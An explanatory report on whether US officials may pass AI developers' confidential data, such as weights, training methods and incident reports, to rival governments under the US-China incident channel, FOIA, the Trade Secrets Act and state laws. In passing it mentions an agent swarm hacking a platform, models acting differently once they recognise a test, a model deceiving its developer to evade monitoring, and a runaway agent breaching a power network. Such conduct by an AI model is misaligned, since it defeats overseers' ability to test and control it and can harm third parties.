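# Can governments share AI developers' trade secrets with rival states?

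## What company information is at stake, and why would a government share it with a rival?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give their governments information they do not make public, under both voluntary agreements and legal duties. One recipient in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under agreements with developers. Some of this information would also be useful to other governments. For example, a warning that someone has tried to steal a powerful model might matter as much to the Chinese government as to the US government.

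The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They are also rival states, since they compete in AI, are not allies, and each have companies that would profit from the other's secrets. An American official who wants to use the channel may have information that a company considers its own and that the law requires officials to protect. Whether that law bars the official from sharing it depends a good deal on what the information is.

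### Trade secrets and other confidential information

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A formula kept in a locked safe qualifies if competitors would pay for it, but not if the company also publishes it on its website. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, and a court cannot restore that secrecy once the whole industry knows the information.

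Confidential business information is any non-public commercial, financial or technical information that a company gives a government. It includes trade secrets as well as more routine information, such as a delivery schedule. The difference matters legally because courts can treat a trade secret as property but are much less likely to treat a delivery schedule that way.

A frontier developer's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. The source code for training and running the model is also valuable. A government can warn a rival about an incident without sharing either. Whether weights are secret also depends on what their holder does with them. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download,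 which leaves no secret to protect.

Training methods are easier to give away by accident than model weights. The weights of a large model are an enormous set of files, but one line of an email can reveal that a certain way of generating practice problems raised a model's scores, and a competitor could start testing it the same day. Knowledge of failed experiments is also valuable, because it saves a competitor the expense of repeating them. An official could therefore reveal a trade secret just by summarizing an incident.

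Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is a harder case. Developers and analysts usually measure it as the total number of arithmetic operations. Some developers publish the figure, and outsiders estimate it for others. A developer that has kept it private can argue that competitors could use the exact number, together with a test score, to work out how efficiently the company trains. If the number is rounded to the nearest power of ten, competitors may learn nothing they had not already guessed.

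Data-centre details are likewise partly public and partly secret. A building that draws as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide, and satellite photographs and planning records show where many of them stand. It is harder to find out which building holds which model's weights or how its security is laid out, though that knowledge is more useful to a thief than to a competitor.

Test results and safety incidents often have the weakest claim to commercial value. Developers publish many of their test scores. An unpublished score on a dangerous-capability test, such as one measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, may embarrass the company, but learning that another company's model did badly on safety does not help a competitor build a better one. A high score for an unreleased model has more commercial value, because competitors can learn from it what has become possible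 and roughly when to expect it on the market.

The developer is often not the only one who knows about an incident. In July 2026, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites the hack among the reasons for growing calls for common safety standards. When an incident has an outside victim, the developer alone cannot decide to keep it secret, but it may still be able to withhold the technical details of how the incident happened.

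### Four acts of disclosure

Lawyers and journalists use "disclosure" for four acts with very different consequences: publishing information, sharing it within one government, sending it to an ally, and sending it to a rival.

An agency that publishes a trade secret destroys it entirely, but the company can at least see that this has happened, and every competitor learns the secret at the same time.

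If the agency instead passes the information to another agency of the same government, it stays secret. The new recipients answer to the same courts and generally face domestic penalties for leaking it.

Those courts have no jurisdiction over an allied government. Instead, the company is usually protected by a confidentiality arrangement, in which the receiving government promises to protect the information. The ally has some incentive to keep this promise, because it can expect to receive less information in future if it doesn't.

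A rival state can sign the same promise of confidentiality, but its officials might have ties to the developer's competitors. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, the practice of using one company's model outputs to train another company's model. Lim and Kok report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six, and that the agencies thought the campaigns likely had "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, a secret given to Chinese officials could stay out of the press and still reach the competitors from whom the developer most wanted to keep it, possibly without the developer ever finding out.

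Rules about one of these acts therefore do not settle whether the others are allowed. For example, a statute that lets an agency refuse a journalist's request for a document does not determine whether the agency may brief a foreign ministry on the document's contents.

### The US-China incident channel

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI again, and that China's foreign ministry confirmed this a few days later. The two countries' last official AI dialogue before the current round was in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

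The United States proposed the alert system on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. China did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal.

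It accepted within the week. After the two presidents met in Washington, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It says the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The fact sheet also announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

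The Chinese account matches it on substance. It also describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that a "communication channel for AI-related incidents will also be set up". The Chinese account still uses the term "AI", although the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term.

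Neither text describes what an alert would contain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kinds of notification each side would give. On November 10, Bessent said that there would be a direct channel for serious incidents and that the US government also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

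The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel. The next Trump-Xi meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

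As of early December 2026, the channel has been agreed, but no specification has been published. An alert might be one sentence over the telephone or a fifty-page technical file, and the two raise very different legal problems. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, has proposed "selective sharing". The two sides would begin with limited information about incidents and would also discuss material that is already public, which raises no trade-secret problem.

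The dialogue could go into much more technical detail than the channel. At the same Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and on how to build sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that actually contain them. The companies hold much of the best knowledge about this, and some of it overlaps with methods they keep secret.

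Companies could also do some of the sharing themselves. Stanciuc cites a report in Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper, that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. That would remove most of the trade-secret problem, since a company is generally free to disclose its own secrets. But the plan still did not include the private sector when Lim and Kok wrote about it in September.

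### Reasons for telling a rival

The reason officials and scholars most often give for sharing is the danger of a misunderstanding. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". Suppose that an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then breaks into a Chinese power company's network. To the Chinese engineers, the intrusion may look just like an attack by the US military. A prompt message from Washington could help if it has enough detail for them to match it against what they are seeing. Reassurance alone would do little to convince them, because a government that had launched an attack would offer the same. The details needed to make the message believable are likely to be the company's information.

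Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same centre, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires the two sides only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, not to have strategic trust in each other. Sun's version would include designated points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

A second motive is to learn about the other side. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks are how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes Chu on the value of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, so each government has a motive to learn a lot while revealing little. If both act on it, neither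 learns anything of interest, so a government that wants specifics about the other side's companies will probably have to offer some about its own.

Future negotiations might require even more company information. James Andrew Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, in part because the necessary data does not exist. Any attempt to produce that data, for instance by comparing how much computing power each side uses, would require company records.

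There is reason to doubt that either side will use the channel well. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts on the existing direct lines. The American government also has reasons to say little. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Officials who believe that will withhold much of the information that secrecy law might allow them to share.

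### An example: Developer A's report

In a hypothetical case, Developer A, an American company, reports to its government that someone has tried to steal the weights of one of its models. The report has six fields.

| Field | Developer A's entry | What outsiders could already know |
|---|---|---|
| Date and kind of incident | October 14, 2026; attempted theft of model weights, in which the intruder got no files out | The intruder knows; probably nobody else |
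| Model name | A-5, a model not yet on sale | Nothing until the launch |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Analysts might guess the order of magnitude |
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | 71 out of 100 on a test of carrying out cyberattacks | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Training method involved | Practice on attack scenarios that a second model writes and grades; the intruder opened notes describing it | Nothing; the company has not published the method |
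| Data-centre location | A site near Columbus, Ohio | The building is visible from the road, but not which model it holds |

The training method is the clearest trade secret of the six. Developer A could reasonably argue that the compute figure and the test score are trade secrets too, at least until A-5 goes on sale. The date and kind of incident would be of little use to a competitor, but they are most of what a foreign government would need to check its own companies for similar break-ins.

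Both governments gain from sharing information about a theft if a criminal gang sent the intruder. But if the rival's own intelligence service did, that service would learn from the report how much Developer A had noticed.

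## Do American secrecy laws forbid officials to disclose company secrets?

An American official who forwarded Developer A's report to Beijing could be committing a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids federal officials to disclose a company's confidential information unless another law authorizes it. The other general laws on company secrets are much less of an obstacle. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request government records, and its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold company secrets but doesn't require them to. The Economic Espionage Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act target people who steal secrets, and both exempt lawful government activity.

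| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA, Exemption 4 | Nothing; it permits an agency to withhold company information from the public | Federal agencies | A requester can sue to get records, but a company cannot sue to keep them back |
| Trade Secrets Act | Disclosing company information without legal authority | Federal officers and employees, and a few others | Federal prosecutors; companies only indirectly, through administrative law |
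| Economic Espionage Act | Stealing trade secrets or knowingly passing on stolen ones | Anyone, except government bodies acting lawfully | Federal prosecutors |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Misappropriating trade secrets | Anyone, with the same exception | The secret's owner, in federal court |

### What Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person" if the information is privileged or confidential. An agency can use it to refuse a journalist who asks for Developer A's report, but FOIA doesn't forbid the agency to release the report. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), partly because FOIA lets judges order an agency to produce records but gives them no power to order an agency to withhold them.

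The exemption still matters to an official planning a foreign transfer, because courts use it to work out what the Trade Secrets Act protects. According to *Exemption 4*, a chapter of the Justice Department's guide to FOIA, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) defines trade secrets narrowly, as valuable secrets that a company uses in making its products. The training method in Developer A's report fits that definition. The test score probably does not. The same court refused to treat information about the features and performance of airbags as a trade secret, because it described the finished product rather than how the manufacturer made it.

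The score could still qualify as confidential commercial information, a much larger category. Courts read "commercial" broadly, but not without limit. In 1998, a federal court in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies on flights were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur on aeroplanes. An attempted break-in at Developer A is arguably a similar chance event. But the D.C. Circuit treated safety reports from a nonprofit nuclear industry institute as commercial, because releasing them could affect the fortunes of the institute's member utilities. A 2015 ruling also protected the names of companies that had joined a government cybersecurity programme. It is therefore easier to argue that the date and kind of an incident are not commercial if the company is not named.

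The information must also come from outside the government. In 1969, a court ruled that the Veterans Administration's test results for hearing aids did not meet this condition, because the agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside and had done the testing itself. If CAISI ran its own cyberattack test on A-5, a requester could make the same argument about the score. That argument might fail, though, because in 2004 another court let the Agriculture Department withhold its inspectors' measurements of raisins at a processing plant. Information that a company supplied can still fall under the exemption when an official summarizes it in an agency document.

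### The Argus Leader test

Until 2019, the hardest question was usually whether information was "confidential". Under a 1974 decision, *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, it was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. Courts later added a third ground, that release would make a government programme less effective. In 1992, the D.C. Circuit created an easier test for information that companies had provided voluntarily, which was confidential if they did not customarily make it public.

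The Supreme Court replaced the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The case concerned a request for individual grocery stores' takings from the federal food-assistance programme, according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court found that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, with no mention of competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

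This makes it easier to keep frontier developers' reports confidential. Under the old test, a lawyer trying to keep a mandatory incident report secret might have struggled to explain how a competitor would profit from reading it. Now the lawyer can point to the company's practice of keeping such reports private and the agency's promise to do the same. But the information must still be commercial, and a company that has already published its compute figure cannot call that figure confidential.

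### Whether foreign sharing weakens the exemption

An agency that officially discloses a record can lose the right to withhold it from everyone else, a loss lawyers call waiver. The Justice Department's *Waiver & Discretionary Disclosure* explains the reasoning by citing a D.C. Circuit decision that an exemption ordinarily serves no purpose once the information is public. Sharing a record within the executive branch does not risk waiver, according to *FOIA Counselor*, a piece of Justice Department guidance. Sending it to a foreign ministry takes it outside the executive branch, so waiver is at least possible.

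The closest case suggests that the government can show records to other states in confidence and still withhold them from the public. In August 1995, Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, gave a closed session of the Security Council a presentation on human rights violations by Bosnian Serb forces. A group later sought the records under FOIA. In *Students Against Genocide v. Dep't of State* (Garland 2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had not waived its right to withhold classified documents by showing them to the Council. The audience included rival states, since China and Russia have permanent seats on the Council. But classified records have their own FOIA exemption, so the decision does not settle whether the government could still withhold a company's unclassified report after showing it to a rival state.

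How an agency shares a record may also matter. FOIA Wiki's *Waiver and Prior Disclosure* describes a case in which the FBI let civil liberties groups read unredacted chapters of its investigations guide for two hours and then took them back. The court found no waiver. An agency that let Chinese officials read a document without leaving them a copy could make a similar argument.

Exemption 4 gives the agency one more argument, because the *Argus Leader* test depends on how the owner treats the information. If an official sends Developer A's training method abroad without asking the company, Developer A is still keeping the method private. If Developer A agrees to the transfer, it should limit its permission to that recipient. In a 2002 case, another appeals court said that documents are no longer secret once their owner lets the government release them to the public.

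### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, applies mainly to officers and employees of the United States. It covers only information that they receive through their work and that concerns a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, equipment, identity, confidential statistics or finances. An official breaks the law by disclosing this information "in any manner or to any extent" without legal authority, whether by giving a foreign embassy a file or by telling it the information over the telephone.

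The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official must lose the job. Prosecutions are rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, a data-gathering centre at Syracuse University, listed two for fiscal year 2026 as of August. In 1989, a federal appeals court narrowed the offence to avoid arbitrary enforcement. It held that the information must be confidential, and that information is confidential only if an official agency policy or a law forbids disclosing it.

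The Act does not bind everyone who may handle a developer's data. Congress has extended it to some outsiders, such as private-sector employees assigned to an agency. In 1992 Congress added people acting on behalf of one housing regulator, so that consultants would face the same penalties as staff. The Act may therefore not cover a contractor who helps another agency test AI models, and it certainly does not cover a Chinese official who receives the information.

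Read literally, the Trade Secrets Act covers almost everything a company tells the government. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), a dispute over a contractor's equal-employment reports. It held that the Act is "at least coextensive" with FOIA's Exemption 4, according to the Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1987). Although FOIA only permits an agency to withhold Developer A's training method, the Act therefore requires it to, unless another law authorizes disclosure. If no FOIA exemption covers a piece of information, FOIA itself authorizes disclosure, so the Act does not prohibit it.

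The extent of the overlap is in some doubt. In 1995, the D.C. Circuit suggested in a footnote that its statement might no longer be accurate, since its 1992 decision had widened Exemption 4. *Argus Leader* widened the exemption again, so a government lawyer could argue that disclosing some of the information now exempt under FOIA is not a crime. The Justice Department wrote in *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) that it was "not at all clear" that the Act should prevent the release of records that the exemption protects only for the government's benefit, but it advised agencies to consult its Criminal Division first. Few officials would want to rely on such an argument to send a company's data to China.

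### What "authorized by law" requires

A cabinet secretary's approval is not enough to authorize a disclosure. In *Chrysler*, the government suggested that the Trade Secrets Act was essentially a law against leaks and did not apply to disclosures that the head of an agency had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had created the Act in 1948 by combining three older statutes, two of which explicitly covered senior officials, and the Court saw no sign that Congress had meant to exempt them.

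The case began when outsiders asked the Defense Logistics Agency for documents about hiring at a Chrysler car plant in Newark, Delaware. The agency was checking that Chrysler, a government contractor, offered equal employment opportunity. Some of the documents listed job titles and the number of people in each job. Labor Department regulations allowed such records to be released, and the government argued that these regulations were the "law" that authorized the release.

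The Court agreed that a regulation can authorize disclosure, but only under three conditions:

1. It must be a substantive rule, one that affects people's rights and obligations. A rule about how an agency runs its own office does not count.
2. It must rest on power that Congress has granted. The grant need not mention the regulation specifically, but a court must reasonably be able to conclude that Congress contemplated rules of that kind.
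3. The agency must have followed the procedures that Congress requires, which usually means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

The Labor Department's regulations met the first condition but failed the other two. They were based on an executive order against discrimination, and the statutes that might have supported the order did not concern the release of trade secrets. The department had also issued the regulations without the formal notice and comment period. The government could not rely on the "housekeeping statute", which lets department heads make rules about their own records. FOIA could not authorize the disclosures either, because it does not apply to information within its exemptions.

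An agency's power to collect information therefore does not automatically include the power to disclose it. The Commerce Department could not authorize transfers to China just by writing a regulation about CAISI's files. The White House fact sheet that announced the incident channel is neither a statute nor a regulation, so it does not meet these conditions by itself. But Congress has explicitly authorized some agencies to share information with foreign governments, and where such a statute applies, the Trade Secrets Act does not forbid the transfer.

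The procedural condition might be easier to meet for foreign sharing, because the usual notice-and-comment rules do not apply to the extent that a regulation involves a military or foreign affairs function. An agency might use this exception to issue a rule on incident alerts quickly, but it would still need authority from Congress.

The authorization can be fairly general. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) lists sources of authorization that courts and attorneys general had accepted: subpoenas, requests from congressional committees, suitable regulations, and powers that a statute necessarily implies. It does not list requests from foreign governments.

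### How a company can block a disclosure

A company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, because the Supreme Court found no sign that Congress meant to let private parties enforce it. Developer A cannot bring criminal charges itself either, and the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute an official for a transfer that the department supports.

The company can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review the actions of federal agencies. The Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law", and the Court held that this includes disclosures that breach the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call such a case a "reverse-FOIA" suit because the company is suing to prevent the release of records rather than to obtain them. The judge normally reviews the agency's decision without holding a new trial on the facts.

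Chrysler could use this route because it knew about the release in advance. The agency told it about the request and later gave it five days' warning of the release, and the company went to court on the day the documents were due out. Developer A might get no warning of an alert sent to Beijing overnight. By the time it found out, a court could no longer protect the secret, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide money damages. Any claim for compensation would need another basis, such as the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes.

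### Sharing between agencies and sharing abroad

CAISI would probably send Developer A's report to other American officials before anyone sent it abroad. The legal basis for this first step is strong. In *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Trade Secrets Act did not prohibit the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest American housing finance companies, from sharing the companies' confidential data with other federal financial regulators.

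The opinion's reasoning only partly supports sharing secrets with a rival state. The Office cited several judges who thought that the Act covers only public disclosure, which would exclude a confidential message to a foreign ministry. But those judges were discussing transfers between federal agencies or use within the government, and the Office did not adopt their view as a general rule. The statute's wording is also broader than their view. The department's lawyers had admitted in 1981 that a literal reading would seem to prohibit even sharing between agencies.

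Much of the Office's remaining reasoning depends on both agencies belonging to the same government. It relied on a presumption that federal agencies may share information freely because the President controls all of them, but the President does not control China's foreign ministry. The Office also noted that the receiving regulators would have to keep the data confidential and would be subject to the Trade Secrets Act, which would not apply to foreign officials.

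According to a 1985 opinion that the Office quoted, courts should not assume Congress meant to deny relevant documents to the officials who help the President make foreign policy. This reasoning would help the State Department obtain Developer A's report, but it does not give the department any power to pass it on.

In one case the Office cited, *Interco v. FTC* (1979), a court did let the Federal Trade Commission share trade secrets outside the federal government, with state attorneys general who provided reasonable assurances of confidentiality. The commission's statute did not explicitly authorize this, but the court read it broadly enough to do so. A lawyer could make the same kind of argument for a foreign recipient if an agency's statute clearly provided for cooperation with foreign governments. That argument would be harder to win, since state attorneys general are American law enforcement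 officials and do not have national companies competing with the one whose secrets they receive. A member of Congress raised the concern about foreign competition in 1979, warning during a House debate on the confidentiality of exporters' shipping data that "foreign competitors would be especially benefited" by disclosure.

The Office found enough authority in the housing regulator's statute, which already let the regulator use other agencies' staff and information. For that reason, and because company data "raises special considerations", the Office declined to rely on any inherent power of the executive branch to share information. The 1999 opinion therefore gives an agency little support for sending company secrets to a rival state unless a statute authorizes it.

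### Why the trade-secret theft laws do not apply

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes stealing trade secrets for a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison. Baker's *Congress Creates Federal Private Right of Action for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court over misappropriation, which state law had previously governed. Both laws are in the same chapter of the criminal code, and section 1833 of that chapter exempts any "otherwise lawful" activity by an American government body.

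The word "otherwise" limits the exemption to transfers that other laws allow. If CAISI sends a secret abroad under a statute that permits it, Developer A cannot sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. If the transfer breaks the Trade Secrets Act, the exemption does not apply, but a prosecutor or the company would still have to prove every element of theft or misappropriation. An employee who secretly sells the same information to a foreign company is not exempt, because the sale is not a government activity.

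### What an agency lawyer would ask

The Justice Department advised agencies in 1985 to consider Exemption 4 first, then the Trade Secrets Act, and then any authority to disclose. For a foreign transfer, a lawyer could follow that order and add a few questions, taking each field of Developer A's report separately:

1. **Is the information already public?** If so, the lawyer can move on to the next field.
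2. **Does Exemption 4 cover it?** The lawyer checks whether it is commercial, came from outside the government and is something the company keeps private. If neither this exemption nor any other applies, the Trade Secrets Act does not stand in the way.
3. **If it does, which law authorizes the disclosure?** The lawyer needs a statute, or a valid regulation resting on one, that extends to foreign governments and covers this recipient and purpose.
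4. **Has the agency set itself a stricter limit?** The housing regulator still had to follow its own disclosure regulations in 1999, even where the Trade Secrets Act allowed it to share. An agreement with the developer may contain further limits.
5. **Could the agency defend the decision in court?** It should record its reasons before the transfer, since a judge would normally review that record.

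If the lawyer finds no authority for the disclosure under the third question, the agency can ask Developer A for permission. The Trade Secrets Act has no explicit exception for consent, but a company that has asked an agency to warn Beijing would find it hard to argue later that the warning should have been kept confidential from Beijing. Without permission, the lawyer would have to remove the protected details before the agency could send the report.

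## What confidentiality terms cover the data AI developers give American governments?

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. A June 2026 executive order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites them to let federal agencies examine their models before release. Both give companies some confidentiality, but neither mentions sharing the information with a foreign government. Two bills in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), don't mention it either.

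Two older federal laws, the Defense Production Act and the Export Control Reform Act, give officials more discretion to disclose information. Under both, officials can compel companies to provide information and must normally keep it confidential, but they can disclose it if they find that national defense or the national interest requires this.

| Channel | What the government gets | Compulsory? | Secrecy promised | Who may receive it | Foreign governments |
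|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reports | Date and short description of a serious incident | Yes | Exempt from public-records requests | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Not listed |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes, for large developers | Same exemption, plus need-to-know access | Staff with a specific need to know | Not listed |
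| CAISI agreements | Access to models for testing | No | Depends on each agreement | Depends on each agreement | Depends on each agreement |
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access to the most capable models | No | Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, left to an unpublished framework | Federal agencies | Not mentioned in the order |
| Defense Production Act | Information needed to administer the Act | Yes | No disclosure if the company asks for confidentiality | Others, after a national-defense finding | Not named, but a finding could help |
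| Export Control Reform Act | Licence applications, required reports, investigation files | Yes, for those whose activities it controls | Withheld from the public | Others, after a national-interest finding | Not named, but a finding could help |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incident reports, risk summaries, outside assessments | It would be | Need-to-know access for incident reports; FOIA exemption for assessments | Commerce Department, Attorney General, participating states | Not mentioned |
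| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Detailed incident reports | It would be | FOIA exemption and limits on use | Other federal agencies; congressional leaders are informed | Not mentioned |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would include Developer A. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

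The definition leaves out many incidents that would interest another government. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The attempted theft at Developer A hurt nobody, so the company would probably not have to report it to California.

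A report can also be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not have to include the training compute, test scores or training method, so a careful developer could usually file a report without revealing a trade secret.

The summaries of internal-use risks are more sensitive. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These models may be months away from release, and competitors would like to know what the models can do. The office must therefore let only staff with "a specific need to know" see the summaries.

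The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. Like Exemption 4, the exemption lets officials refuse a journalist's request, but it does not determine who else may see the records. The California Legislature justified it by saying that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident.

A separate clause lets California's Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It does not expressly bar other recipients, but a court would have little reason to add a foreign ministry to a list of only American bodies. The clause does not cover the internal-use summaries, so even sending those to the federal government would need another legal basis.

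Under SB 53, officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security before passing on an incident report, but they can still send it. SB 53 puts no conditions on what the federal government does with a report it receives, but the Trade Secrets Act then applies.

Developers have more control over what they publish. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An American diplomat could give the published version to the Chinese government without raising any trade-secret problem.

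California may receive less than this. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law or guidance document instead of a report to the state. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal testing contract with a strict secrecy clause could override part of the duty to report.

### New York and Illinois

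New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers less time to report a safety incident. They will have 72 hours once the law takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. New York's general public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as other commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. The competitive-injury condition resembles the test federal courts used before *Argus Leader*. Illinois also passed a frontier AI law in 2026.

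The federal Trade Secrets Act does not protect a report while a state government holds it, because the Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees. If a state official gave a report to a Chinese consulate, whether that was an offence would depend mainly on state law.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute described the agreements as memoranda of understanding but did not include their text in the announcement, so readers cannot tell from it what the government promised about secrecy.

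It matters whether an agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a contract under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used these agreements for the members of its AI safety consortium, but the testing agreements with individual developers may not take the same form.

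If they do, developers have unusually strong protection. The statute forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from its partner, with no exception for the national interest. An official who wanted to send Developer A's training method to Beijing would have to overcome this ban as well as the Trade Secrets Act, and would probably need the company's consent.

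The research-agreement statute could also protect CAISI's own test results, which Exemption 4 may not cover because they do not come from outside the government. It lets a laboratory protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. A score that CAISI measured on model A-5 could qualify. But this protection is optional (the laboratory "may" apply it), so CAISI would have more freedom to share its own score than to share the company's notes.

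CAISI also lacks a founding statute that could settle such questions. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. Developers can grant access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", organizations that receive it early to strengthen their defences. The government therefore sees the model earlier than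 it would if the 30 days ran up to the public release, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out.

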